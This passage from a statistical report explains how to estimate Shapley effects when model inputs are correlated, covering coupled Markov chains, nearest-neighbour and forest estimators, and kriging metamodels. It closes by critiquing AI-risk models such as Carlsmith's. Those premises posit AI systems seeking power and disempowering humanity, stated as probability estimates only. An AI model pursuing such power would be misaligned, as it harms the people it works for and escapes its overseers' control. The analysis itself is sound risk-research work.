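Sometimes the analyst can draw all the inputs together but cannot directly draw some of them given the others. In the flood model, she can easily draw the location and scale of the flood distribution first and then the loads. But to estimate Shapley effects, she also has to fix a flood load and redraw the location and scale given that load, and this conditional distribution has no standard form. An elicited model can have the same problem if a shared driver is linked to the inputs by anything more complicated than a normal distribution.

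The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chain starts from the original draw. At each step, the analyst proposes a new location and scale from their original distributions. She always accepts the proposal if it makes the fixed load more likely than the current values do. Otherwise, she accepts it with probability equal to the proposal's likelihood divided by the current one. After many steps, the chain's values follow the conditional distribution given the load. If she stops too early, the values still depend on the starting point, and repeating the procedure does not remove the resulting bias in the estimate.

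Hirono and Goda remove this bias with a second chain that runs one step behind the first and uses the same random numbers. Let h be half the squared difference between the original output and the output at the chain's current values. If $Z_t$ is the state of the first chain after t steps, $\tilde{Z}_t$ that of the second, and τ the time at which they meet, the corrected estimate from step k is

$$h(Z_k) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{\tau-1}\left[h(Z_t) - h(\tilde{Z}_{t-1})\right]$$

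At each step, the two chains have the same distribution, so each bracket is on average the change in the expected value of h between steps t − 1 and t. Adding these changes to the estimate at step k gives, on average, its long-run value. Once the chains have met, they stay together, so the later terms are zero and the sum ends. The chains must be certain to meet and converge, which shared random numbers alone don't guarantee. Hirono and Goda prove both properties for each of their test models. In the flood model, the chains met after about two steps on average and 15 at most.

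They also share random numbers across the steps of an order, as with exact draws. Compared with using separate random numbers, sharing them reduced the total variance of the estimates by 60% to 78% in the flood model and a model of how well a material conducts, whose inputs are nine cells that each contain a good or a poor conductor. In a smaller test with eight correlated binary inputs, the reduction was 47%.

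Correcting for bias helped less than the sharing did. Hirono and Goda compared methods on the flood model, using about 5,100 model runs per estimate. The table gives the root-mean-square error for each input, in squared units of water level.

| Method | Narrow parameter ranges | Wide parameter ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected chains, shared random numbers | 0.0177 | 0.0214 |
| Same chains without the correction | 0.0176 | 0.0198 |
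| Exact conditional draws, shared random numbers | 0.0186 | 0.0219 |
| Corrected chains, separate random numbers | 0.0365 | 0.0349 |
| Exact conditional draws, separate random numbers | 0.0339 | 0.0355 |
| Longer chains without the correction | 0.0462 | 0.0482 |

Short chains without the correction did as well as or slightly better than the full method, because their bias was small compared with the random error. The longer chains did badly because they used so many runs that the budget covered only 23 or 24 orders instead of more than 500.

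More runs reduce the random error but not the bias. For the eight binary inputs, whose exact effects are known, the error after 8,192 orders was 0.0161 with the corrected chains and 0.0197 with the uncorrected ones. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.75% of the time with the correction and 83.25% without it. To match the accuracy of exact conditional draws with shared random numbers, the corrected chains needed 3.3 times as many runs, and an estimator modelled on Song and colleagues' needed 3.6 times as many. An analyst who can sample the conditional distributions directly therefore has no reason to use Markov chains.

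### Standard errors

Any method based on random orders gives each input a credit in each order, and the spread of an input's credits shows how precise their average is. If $c_j^{(r)}$ is the credit of input j in order r, the standard error of input j's average credit is the standard deviation of the $c_j^{(r)}$ over the N orders, divided by √N.

A Shapley effect is this average divided by the estimated output variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$, which is itself uncertain. If Hirono and Goda's method provides the credits, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the average of the $v^{(r)}$, and the standard error of the effect is

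$$\mathrm{SE}(\widehat{\mathrm{Sh}}_j) = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\left(c_j^{(r)} - \widehat{\mathrm{Sh}}_j\, v^{(r)}\right)^2}$$

The formula compares each credit with the input's usual share of that order's total, because an order with unusually large credits raises both the numerator and the denominator.

Song and colleagues' program estimates Var(Y) from a separate sample and treats the estimate as exact. It computes standard errors from the spread of the credits, which already contain the noise from sampling the conditional variances. The standard errors therefore include this noise, although Iooss, Song and colleagues write in the documentation that they reflect only the random choice of orders. The input R adds the same amount in every order, so its standard error would be zero if only the choice of orders counted, but it is the largest of the three.

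The program leaves out the error in estimating Var(Y). Overestimating Var(Y) moves all the effects towards 1/d, and underestimating it moves them away from 1/d. In the three-factor example with $N_v$ = 10,000, this adds an error of about 0.35 points for D, which raises its standard error from 0.53 to 0.63 points.

The standard errors of the exact version are less reliable. The program by Song, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *R/shapleyPermEx.R*, averages the sampling variance over the orders but does not then divide by the number of orders, as it should because each order uses fresh draws. In the three-factor example, this makes the standard errors about 2.4 times too large. With $N_o$ = 1, there is no spread to measure, so the program returns a standard error of zero. It is better to repeat the whole calculation several times and estimate the standard error from the spread of the results.

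Song and colleagues, cited by Iooss and Prieur, bound the standard error of an effect at 1/√m for m random orders, or one percentage point for 10,000 orders. The bound is useful for planning, but it cannot hold for every model, because a sample variance from three runs can be extremely noisy if the output has a long tail. If very rare runs account for most of the variance, as on the risk scale of the three-factor example, the sample may contain none of them, and the computed standard error will then also be far too small.

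### Whether two ranks differ

To test whether T ranks above R, the analyst computes the difference between their credits in each order and divides the average difference by its standard error. Combining the two inputs' standard errors as if the errors were independent can understate the uncertainty. An estimate of C(u) that is too high adds to the credit of one input and takes the same amount from the next, so the errors tend to have opposite signs. With 10,000 random orders in the three-factor example, the standard error of the difference between T and R is 0.99 points, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.79.

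The true difference is 17.2 points, and about 130 orders, or 800 runs, are enough to bring the standard error down to half of that. If the correlation between D and T were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the difference would be only 3.4 points, and she would need about 4,600 orders, or 27,500 runs. An error in the estimate of Var(Y) has almost no effect on such a test, because it scales all the differences by the same factor.

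With many inputs, some neighbours in the ranking will seem to differ by chance. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so to keep the probability of any false difference below 5%, the analyst should require a difference of about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2. The analyst can also resample the orders with replacement a few hundred times, recompute the ranking each time, and report how often each input keeps its rank.

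In their study of weld inspection, Iooss and Prieur used 10,000 orders for 11 inputs, which gave 95% intervals about four percentage points wide. They sorted the inputs into four groups but warned that the remaining uncertainty made the grouping questionable. The gap between the inputs with Shapley effects above 20% and the one at 11% is much larger than the error, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the five inputs grouped between 6% and 8%.

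Very small standard errors are of little use when the inputs are elicited, because an error of 0.25 in the correlation between D and T moves T's effect by about seven points. A standard error of one point is already small by comparison, so further runs are better used to repeat the analysis with other correlations.

### Negative estimates and wrong totals

Shapley effects cannot be negative, but their estimates can, because each credit is a difference between two noisy numbers. A negative estimate within about two standard errors of zero is normal for an unimportant input. For the length of the river in the flood model, Hirono and Goda obtained a slightly negative value, about 1.1 standard errors below zero, and left it as it was. If an analyst sets such values to zero, the effects add up to more than 100%. (Iooss and Prieur attribute negative values in the weld study to the normal approximation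 behind their intervals. That can explain an interval that extends below zero, but not a negative estimate.)

An estimate many standard errors below zero indicates a biased method. In the flood model with wide parameter ranges, the location parameter's estimated contribution from the short chains without correction was −0.0063, with a standard error of 0.0014. The correction added 0.0129, which made the estimate positive. Swapped coordinates can also cause a negative estimate.

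If the method doesn't fix the sum of the unnormalized effects in advance, that sum can also be checked against the variance of an ordinary sample of outputs. The two should agree within their errors. For the eight binary inputs, the true variance is 3.371. The corrected chains gave an average sum of 3.370, and the uncorrected ones gave 3.276, which is more than 20 standard errors too low. In Song and colleagues' algorithms, the sum always equals the estimate of Var(Y) because they use that estimate for the full set of inputs, so the agreement is not evidence that the effects are accurate.

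Swapping correlated inputs also passes this test, because replacing every coordinate gives a proper independent draw of the vector. The analyst could detect that error by trying the method on a linear Gaussian model with the same correlation matrix, since the exact effects for that model can be calculated.

### Choosing a method

If the inputs are independent, Goda's original estimator is the simplest choice. If they are dependent and the analyst can draw from the conditional distributions, the number of inputs decides between sets and random orders. Broto and colleagues' procedure needs at least $3(d-1)\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ runs to give every set one variance estimate, and this number grows very quickly:

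| Inputs | Minimum runs for the set procedure | Runs for 10,000 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 270,000 |
| 15 | 270,000 | 420,000 |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 570,000 |
| 30 | 13.5 billion | 870,000 |

For up to about ten inputs, the set procedure is better for any budget above several thousand runs, and it also provides the closed indices and the interactions. At 15 inputs, it needs several hundred thousand runs. With more than 15 inputs, random orders are usually the only option. If the analyst can share random numbers between conditional draws, Goda's version for dependent inputs is preferable, as it needs only 310,000 runs for 10,000 orders of 30 inputs.

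An analyst who cannot draw from the conditional distributions directly should use Markov chains with shared random numbers. Short chains without the correction are good enough for a few hundred orders, but she should add the correction for thousands of orders or for inputs with effects near zero.

None of these methods works with only 1,000 runs for ten inputs. Song and colleagues' algorithm could use only 37 random orders with that many runs, and the standard errors could be as large as 16 points. If the model is too slow for more runs, an analyst has to fit a metamodel first. If she has only a fixed sample of inputs, she can replace conditional draws with nearest neighbours from that sample.

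## Estimating the effects from a fixed sample or an expensive model

An analyst may have only a table of past cases, in which each row gives one set of input values and the resulting output. She can then use neighbouring rows in place of conditional draws. If she has a model but it is so slow that she can run it only a few hundred times, she can replace it with a metamodel, which is a fast approximation fitted to those runs. Both methods introduce an error that does not shrink when she repeats the calculation.

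### Neighbouring rows in place of conditional draws

The estimators for correlated inputs need C(u), the average variance that remains when the analyst knows every input outside a set u. Broto and colleagues estimate it from a table in four steps:

1. Pick a row at random.
2. Find the three rows closest to it in the inputs outside u, counting the row itself as one of them.
3. Compute the sample variance of the three outputs.
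4. Repeat for many random rows and average the variances.

For u = {T} in the three-factor example, the three rows have similar values of R and D, so their outputs differ mostly because of T. But small differences in R and D add to the spread of the outputs, so the estimate is too high.

If the analyst can still run the model, a version that Broto and colleagues call "mix" removes most of this error. She keeps R and D at the first row's values, takes only T from the neighbours, and runs the model on these combinations. If the correlation between D and T is 0.5, the true variance remaining from T is 0.75. When neighbours typically differ by 0.3 in both R and D, the table-only version gives about 1.08 and the mix version gives 0.76.

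Broto and colleagues tried both versions on the ten-input linear model from their other tests, using a table of 10,000 rows. The typical error of an estimated effect was 2.7 percentage points with the table alone, 2.6 with the mix version, and 2.4 with exact conditional draws, so using the table reduced accuracy only slightly in this test.

They also prove that the estimates converge to the true effects as the table and the number of repetitions grow. The model must be bounded, and the inputs, some of which may be categorical, must have a bounded joint density that is continuous almost everywhere. This rules out exact copies of a continuous input. (It also rules out their own test, since a linear function of Gaussian inputs is unbounded.)

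Convergence can be very slow when many inputs are fixed. For smooth models and continuous inputs on a bounded region, where the density stays above some positive level, Broto and colleagues show that the error with k fixed inputs shrinks at least about as fast as $N^{-1/(2k)}$ for a table of N rows. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rows with one fixed input and about 262,000 times as many with nine, because neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. If 1,000 points are drawn uniformly at random from the unit interval, a point's nearest neighbour is typically 0.0005 away. In a nine-dimensional unit cube, it is about 0.4 away, and still about 0.3 away with 10,000 points.

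Broto and colleagues estimated Shapley effects for air pollution data, using 1,041 observations of ozone concentration and nine inputs, including weather forecasts and nitrogen oxide levels. They estimated that the inputs explained only 57% of the variance. Their theory applies only when the inputs fully determine the output, so they fitted three metamodels and analysed the fitted values instead. All three gave similar results. The temperature forecast had the largest effect, followed by an ozone forecast from a fluid-mechanics model, and the other inputs had small effects.

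They estimated that the nine inputs explained 90% to 93% of the variance of the metamodels' outputs, and they interpret this as a sign that the metamodels do not overfit. The correct figure is 100%, because a metamodel's output is an exact function of its inputs. The missing 7% to 10% is the error from comparing rows that are not identical, and the 57% is probably too low for the same reason.

### Random forests

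Searching for neighbours in every set of inputs is slow when there are many inputs. *SHAFF* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the rows step by step into groups with similar outputs.

SHAFF fits one forest to the table. To predict the output from the inputs in u alone, it sends a case down each tree and follows both branches wherever the tree splits on an input outside u. The case lands in several groups, and the tree's prediction is the average output of the training rows that land in all of them. The method can handle dependence because these are real rows with similar values of the inputs in u, so their other inputs approximately follow their conditional distribution given the inputs in u.

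The method also saves time by evaluating only a few hundred sets, favoring those whose inputs often occur together along the trees' branches. It then finds the Shapley effects by a weighted regression of each set's explained variance on its members.

Bénard and colleagues compared SHAFF with a method by Williamson and Feng, which fits a new forest for every set, and with SAGE, which draws the missing inputs ignoring their correlation with the known ones. The table gives the absolute errors summed over all inputs, where 1 is the whole output variance.

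| Test | SHAFF | Williamson and Feng | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 15 inputs, two of them exact copies of a third | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| The same with 85 more irrelevant inputs | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Strong interactions, 15 inputs, correlations up to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

SHAFF has the lowest error in every row, but all three methods do poorly in the second. The true effects add up to 0.95, because 5% of the output variance is noise, so returning zero for every input would give an error of 0.95.

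Most of SHAFF's advantage comes from its choice of sets. When Bénard and colleagues chose the sets without using the forest, the errors in the first and third tests rose to 0.55 and 0.29. When they kept SHAFF's choice of sets but fitted a new forest for each one, the errors were 0.23 and 0.13, slightly below SHAFF's. When they used TreeSHAP, a fast method for explaining tree-based models, for the conditional predictions, the errors were 1.18 and 1.49.

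Bénard and colleagues prove that SHAFF converges to the true effects, but under conditions far from ordinary use. The number of sets has to grow faster than the number of rows times the number of trees. The first test used 500 sets, while its 3,000 rows times 500 trees came to 1.5 million. The theorem also requires a density bounded away from zero, which excludes Gaussian inputs and exact copies, so the evidence for SHAFF with such inputs comes from the tests. SHAFF makes the effects add up to the share of variance that the forest explains. This share was 86% in the first test, so many of the effects came out slightly too low.

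### Which programs handle dependent inputs

A program can accept a sample of correlated inputs and still compute effects that are correct only for independent ones. The table lists the main programs. Those with names in code type belong to the R package "sensitivity". *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures* (Iooss, Da Veiga and colleagues, 2026) documents version 1.31.0 of the package.

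| Program | What the analyst supplies | Dependent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `shapleyPermEx`, `shapleyPermRand` | The model and conditional draws | Yes |
| `shapleyLinearGaussian` | Coefficients and a covariance matrix | Yes, for linear Gaussian models |
| `shapleySubsetMc`, `shapleysobol_knn` | A table | Yes, with neighbour error |
| `pme_knn`, for proportional marginal effects | A table | Yes, with neighbour error |
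| SHAFF | A table | Yes |
| ShapleyX | A table | No |

`shapleySubsetMc` is Broto and colleagues' own program. Bénard and colleagues could not finish their experiments with it in 24 hours on 16 processor cores, even with ten inputs. The newer `shapleysobol_knn` can run in parallel and switches to an approximate neighbour search above 2,000 rows. It uses two neighbours by default. For the similarly named *shapleysobol.knn* in another R package, the recommended number of neighbours is two for regression and three for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a risk crosses a threshold.

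The units of the inputs can change these programs' estimates, but not the true effects. According to R Documentation's *Data given Shapley effects estimation via nearest-neighbors procedure*, `shapleysobol_knn` uses ordinary Euclidean distance and rescales the inputs only on request. Without rescaling, entering timelines in months instead of years makes their differences count twelve times as much in the search for neighbours. Switching the rescaling on, or putting the inputs on a common scale beforehand, avoids this problem.

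The ordinary bootstrap draws rows with replacement, so some rows appear more than once. The nearest neighbour of a repeated row is then its own copy, with the same output, which makes the remaining variance look too small. To avoid this, `shapleysobol_knn` draws 80% of the rows without replacement, but these subsamples overlap heavily. For an estimate that behaves like an average, the spread across subsamples is only $\sqrt{0.2/0.8}$, or half, of the true standard error. If the program does not correct for this, its bootstrap intervals need to be twice as wide. Even then, they do not include the error from using neighbours whose inputs do not match exactly.

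In *ShapleyX*, Bennett (2025) recommends the Python package of the same name for correlated inputs. The package fits a sum of polynomials to the table, uses the squared coefficients to assign part of the variance to each set of inputs, and divides that part equally among the inputs in the set. This rule is correct only for independent inputs. In the three-factor example, it would assign about 66.7% of the variance to D and 16.7% each to T and R at every correlation between D and T short of ±1. Bennett lists "direct modeling under dependence" as future work.

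The only test in Bennett's paper has six independent inputs. From 256 runs, ShapleyX estimated the two largest effects at 36.0% and 34.5%; the exact value of both is 34.7%. But three of the six nominal 95% bootstrap intervals did not contain the true value. The estimates are good enough for a ranking when the inputs are independent, but the intervals are too narrow.

### Kriging metamodels

When each run takes minutes or hours, the analyst can fit a metamodel to the runs she can afford and then apply any of the simulation methods to it. Iooss and Prieur use kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression. It treats the unknown function as a random surface whose heights at nearby points are strongly correlated. Given the outputs y of the completed runs, the prediction at a new point x is

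$$\hat f(x) = h(x) + k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} (y - h)$$

h(x) is a simple trend, such as a linear regression, and h without an argument is the list of its values at the completed runs. K contains the correlations between the runs, and k(x) contains those between the new point x and each run. The prediction is the trend plus a correction based on the trend's errors at nearby runs. Kriging also provides a variance for each prediction, which is zero at the completed runs and grows with distance from them.

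The usual measure of a metamodel's fit is the predictivity Q², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error at points left out of the fit to the output variance. A perfect metamodel has a Q² of 1, and one that predicts no better than the mean has a Q² of 0.

Iooss and Prieur tested this on the Ishigami function, with a correlation between its first and third inputs. They fitted metamodels to 50, 100 and 200 runs, which gave predictivities of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98. They then estimated the Shapley effects from about 82,000 evaluations of each metamodel and compared them with estimates from the function itself. The effects were satisfactory at a predictivity of 0.98, but their accuracy fell quickly as predictivity declined. Later in the paper, they describe this result more favorably, as evidence that a predictivity close to 0.9 gives effects rather close to the exact ones.

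A metamodel with a predictivity of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unpredicted, and all of that error could come from one input that the metamodel ignores. Such a metamodel can identify an input with an effect of 50%, but it cannot show that another input has an effect below 3%.

### The inspection of a weld

Iooss and Prieur relied on the more generous reading in their study of weld inspection. The French electricity company EDF uses a program called ATHENA2D to simulate how ultrasound travels through a steel weld. The output is the strength of the echo from a defect. The 11 inputs, all Gaussian, are four elastic coefficients of the steel and the orientation of its grains in seven regions of the weld.

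An earlier study had treated all 11 inputs as independent, although the welding process links the orientations. Engineers therefore estimated a correlation matrix from physical models of welding and solidification. The correlation between orientations is 0.96 for regions 5 and 6, 0.95 for regions 6 and 7, 0.80 for regions 1 and 2, and −0.35 for regions 4 and 6. The elastic coefficients are independent of the orientations.

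Iooss and Prieur could afford 500 runs. A kriging metamodel fitted to them had a predictivity of 0.87, compared with 0.25 for a linear model. From about 300,000 evaluations of the metamodel, they obtained this ranking:

| Inputs | Shapley effect of each |
|---|---|
| Orientations in regions 1 and 3 | Above 20% |
| Orientation in region 2 | 11% |
| Orientations in regions 4 to 7, elastic coefficient C11 | 6% to 8% |
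| Elastic coefficients C13, C33 and C55 | Below 3% |

In the earlier study, C33 and the orientation in region 4 were among the influential inputs, with indices above 9%. Iooss and Prieur attribute the difference to the correlations. That may be right, but they compared normalized total Sobol indices from one metamodel with Shapley effects from another, so the change of index or metamodel could also explain part of the difference.

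The top of the ranking is more reliable than the bottom. The 95% intervals cover the sampling error but not the metamodel's error, and the metamodel fails to predict 13% of the variance, which is more than the share attributed to any input below the top two. Iooss and Prieur found that fixing C13, C33 and C55 reduced the variance only slightly, but they measured this on the metamodel too, so the check would not have revealed an effect of C33 that the metamodel had failed to capture.

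Iooss and Prieur also refitted the metamodel with 100, 200, 300 and 400 runs. With 100 and 200 runs, its predictivity was negative, meaning that it predicted worse than the mean. Predictivity was 0.29 with 300 runs and 0.55 with 400. Yet the effects from 100 and 200 runs were close to the final ones, and nearly all had settled by 300. Iooss and Prieur take this as a reason for confidence in the results. It could equally be a reason for doubt, because a metamodel that cannot predict the output captures little of the model's behaviour, so its effects may largely reflect the correlation matrix and the smoothness that kriging assumes.

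### Separating the two errors

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, measure the metamodel's error directly. A kriging metamodel describes a distribution of functions that pass through the completed runs. They draw several hundred functions from this distribution and compute the Shapley effects of each. For every function, they also resample the simulated outputs by bootstrap. Outputs that share the same fixed inputs are not independent, so the bootstrap resamples them together as a block.

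The result is a grid of estimates, with a row for each function and a column for each bootstrap sample. If H is the function and X the sample, the variance of an estimated effect splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Sh}}_i) \approx \mathrm{Var}_H\!\left(E_X[\widehat{\mathrm{Sh}}_i \mid H]\right) + \mathrm{Var}_X\!\left(E_H[\widehat{\mathrm{Sh}}_i \mid X]\right)$$

The first term is the variance of the row averages and measures the metamodel's error. The second is the variance of the column averages and measures the sampling error. The sum leaves out any interaction between the two, although Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque write it with an equals sign. If the first term is larger, the analyst needs more runs of the real model. If the second is larger, more evaluations of the metamodel are enough, and these take almost no computing time.

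The first test used a linear model with three Gaussian inputs, two of them correlated, and a metamodel fitted to only ten runs. The metamodel had a predictivity of 0.90, and its error was larger than the sampling error. In the second test, a metamodel fitted to 200 runs of the Ishigami function had a predictivity of 0.98. Estimates from 26,600 evaluations of this metamodel varied less than estimates from 4,600 runs of the function itself. A good metamodel can therefore give more precise estimates than direct simulation with 23 times as many runs, though the inputs in this second test were independent.

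The method needs a lot of memory when there are many inputs. The analyst has to simulate each function jointly at all the sampled points, since separate draws would add noise that looks like output variance. Ten inputs and 10,000 random orders require 270,000 points, and their covariance matrix alone would take up nearly 600 gigabytes. The analyst can use fewer orders. Alternatively, she can fit several kinds of metamodel and compare the effects, as Broto and colleagues did with the ozone data, although different metamodels can miss the same behavior.

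### Signs of trouble

To check whether the neighbours are too far apart, the analyst should repeat the calculation with two, three, five and ten neighbours, and again with half the rows. Changes in the effects well beyond the standard errors indicate bias. If the model has no noise, she can also set `shapleysobol_knn` to treat the output as noisy. The program then estimates the share of variance that all the inputs explain together instead of setting it to 100%, and the shortfall from 100% shows the error from imperfect neighbours. If her inputs are roughly Gaussian, she can also use the test on a linear Gaussian model, with an artificial output computed from the rows of her own table.

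Predictivity is an average, so it can be high even when the fit is bad in regions with few runs. If 200 runs follow the joint distribution of the three-factor example, only two or three of them have both D and T in their top 5%, and on the risk scale such cases account for much of the variance. The analyst should compute the prediction error separately for these cases, check the kriging variance there, and add runs where either is large. She could also spread the runs evenly over the range of each input from the start. With D and T between −3 and 3, about ten of 200 runs would then have both inputs in their top 5%, and the runs would still be useful if she later changed the correlation. If she spreads the runs evenly, she should measure the predictivity on a separate set of runs drawn from the joint distribution.

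Near-duplicate inputs are easy to find by predicting each input from all the others. In the weld study, the correlation matrix implies that the other six orientations explain about 98% of the variance of the orientation in region 7. Tables and metamodels contain little information about what such an input does by itself.

Even with exact conditional draws, the estimates may be inaccurate. When Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque gave two inputs a correlation of 0.9, the bootstrap intervals for their total Sobol indices contained the true values less and less often as the number of runs grew. At 0.99, the true values lay outside the bootstrap distributions. They did not determine the cause, but the estimator is unbiased in theory, so the error may be in the program.

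To check for this problem, the analyst can recompute the effects on several subsamples. If the total for two nearly duplicate inputs stays steady but the split between them varies, she should report a single share for the pair.

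## Applying the method to models of AI risk

Quantitative models of AI risk usually multiply a few factors that experts have estimated separately. On a log scale the product becomes a sum, as in the three-factor example, so an analyst who has a joint distribution of the factors can compute Shapley effects. Published models rarely include a joint distribution; they give the uncertainty of each factor but little information about which factors would turn out high or low together.

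### A chain of conditional probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability that unintended power-seeking by AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
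| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Premise 1 corresponds roughly to T in the three-factor example and premise 3 to D. Premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how governments and companies respond, which R represents.

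If each premise in the chain has a single probability, conditioning each premise on the earlier ones accounts for dependence between them, since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) holds however strongly A and B depend on each other. But an analyst who is unsure about the probabilities themselves still has to say whether her uncertainties about them are correlated.

Take a chain of two premises, and suppose that the probability of the first, and of the second given the first, could each be 20% or 60% with equal chance. If two unrelated questions decide the two values, the average product is 40% × 40% = 16%. If the same question decides both, the product is either 4% or 36%, with an average of 20%. The difference is the covariance of the two uncertain probabilities:

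$$E[p_1 p_2] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

An analyst can also reach 20% using a single probability for each premise. If she learned that the first premise was true, the higher value would become three times as likely as the lower one, so her probability for the second premise should rise from 40% to 50%. Multiplying 40% by 50% gives 20%. But she has to make this update in her head, and Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine it properly and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

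Correlation affects the spread of the result more than its average. If six premises have equally wide distributions on a log scale and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the log risk is 2.5 times what it would be if the premises were independent. Carlsmith ran two sensitivity tests, neither of which ranks the premises. In the first, he entered low estimates for all the premises and then high ones, which gave about 1% and about 40%. Moving every premise in the same direction amounts to assuming perfect correlation. In the second, he sampled from ranges, which narrowed the result somewhat, but he noted that the sampling missed some correlations.

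### How sampling keeps or destroys correlation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates turned the chain into a simulation. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, and asked for probabilities similar to Carlsmith's, but conditional on advanced AI being invented. For each of 5,000 simulated cases, Bates picked one answer to each question at random and multiplied them, so the answers in a case can come from different people. If one respondent had answered 20% to both questions of the two-premise chain and another had answered 60% to both, their own products would be 4% and 36%, but half of the simulated cases would combine an answer from each and give 12%. This procedure makes the factors independent even if the respondents' answers were strongly correlated. Bates acknowledges this, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

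The simulation puts the risk below 3% in slightly more than half of cases, and Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds (an average on the log-odds scale). A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the public forum version, objected that a person who has to bet should use the ordinary average, which was 9.65%. Positive correlation between the factors would leave the average log risk unchanged but raise the average risk. So with a better treatment of dependence, Bates's typical case might stay about the same, but the probability relevant to a bet would probably rise, and very low and very high risks would both become more common.

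An interactive version of Carlsmith's model, built with the modelling program Analytica, also assumes independence. For each premise, it fits a distribution on the log-odds scale to several reviewers' answers, and it draws the six probabilities separately. Its makers acknowledge that the covariances are probably not zero. When their sensitivity analysis starts from Carlsmith's probabilities and widens all six distributions together, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

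In a time-dependent variant of the chain, the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or another disaster happens first. The simulation independently draws the dates from survey answers and keeps the probabilities at their averages. Timelines still affect alignment, because a later invention of AI gives researchers longer to find a solution. Moving the invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk from out-of-control AI. This tests one input, and the result depends on the assumption that time is what alignment research lacks.

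*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the correlation that Bates's sampling removes. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a risk-management organisation. The expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Every simulated case takes all its factors from the same expert, so if the experts who expect more attackers also expect more damage, the simulation preserves that pattern.

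The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how experts give a best guess and an interval for one parameter at a time. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each answer and describe no link between an expert's factors except a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI capability. The covariance in the simulation therefore comes from differences between experts. It leaves out how each expert believes the factors move together, which a mixture of their beliefs should also include.

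The benchmark score could supply much of the missing correlation, because it influences all the factors that AI can change. Murray and colleagues fix it at either the best score of current systems or a perfect score, and a fixed score cannot make the factors correlated. But their model also accepts a distribution of scores. If an analyst who was unsure how capable attackers' AI would be entered one, the factors would become correlated without experts having to answer questions about correlations. This would spare them considerable work, since one ransomware model already required 50 estimates from each expert.

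### Shapley values without Shapley effects

Murray and colleagues report Shapley values, but these are not Shapley effects. They divide the change in risk between a world without useful AI and a world in which attackers have it. The players are the four factors, and the worth of a set is the logarithm of the risk when the factors in the set have their average values with AI and the rest have their average values without it. Because the model multiplies the factors, each one adds the same amount in every order:

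$$\phi_i = \log \frac{\text{mean of factor } i \text{ with AI}}{\text{mean of factor } i \text{ without AI}}$$

A factor can account for much of this change and none of the uncertainty. Suppose AI is certain to quadruple the number of attackers, and will multiply the damage per attack by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average damage per attack stays the same, so the number of attackers accounts for 100% of the change. All the variance comes from the damage per attack, so its Shapley effect is 100%. A defender who wants to know where AI makes attacks worse needs each factor's share of the change, while a researcher who wants to make the forecast more precise needs the Shapley effects.

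The formula also ignores dependence between the factors, because it compares products of their averages. If the factors are positively correlated, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages. When some experts expect both more attackers and more damage, part of the increase in mean risk comes from that covariance, and the formula does not attribute that part to any of the four factors.

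Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution to uncertainty with Borgonovo's delta, which is how far the distribution of total risk moves, on average, when that factor becomes known. Delta is the same for risk and log risk, which helps when the damage estimates have long tails. Like the first-order Sobol index, it includes the information a factor gives about the others, and the values for correlated factors do not add up to 100%. Murray and colleagues find that no single factor is enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and infer that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. This does not follow, because no input is sufficient alone in the three-factor example either, yet D's Shapley effect is nearly twice T's.

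Bates comes closer to ranking the factors. For each premise, Bates plots the distribution of answers in "safe" cases, where the risk is below 3%, and in "dangerous" ones, where it is above 35%. The premises whose two curves differ most are the most informative about which kind of world we live in. For an AI that is out of control, the most informative premise is the probability that misaligned AI, once it has started to gain power, goes on to disempower humanity. A target Shapley effect for crossing 3% would give similar information as one number per factor. It would also account for correlation, whereas two correlated premises could both have curves that differ widely even if only one of them matters much to the product.

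None of these models was published with Shapley effects. Carlsmith reports a range, Bates compares distributions, and Murray and colleagues report Shapley values for a change in the mean, and delta for the uncertainty.

### Do short timelines go with hard alignment?

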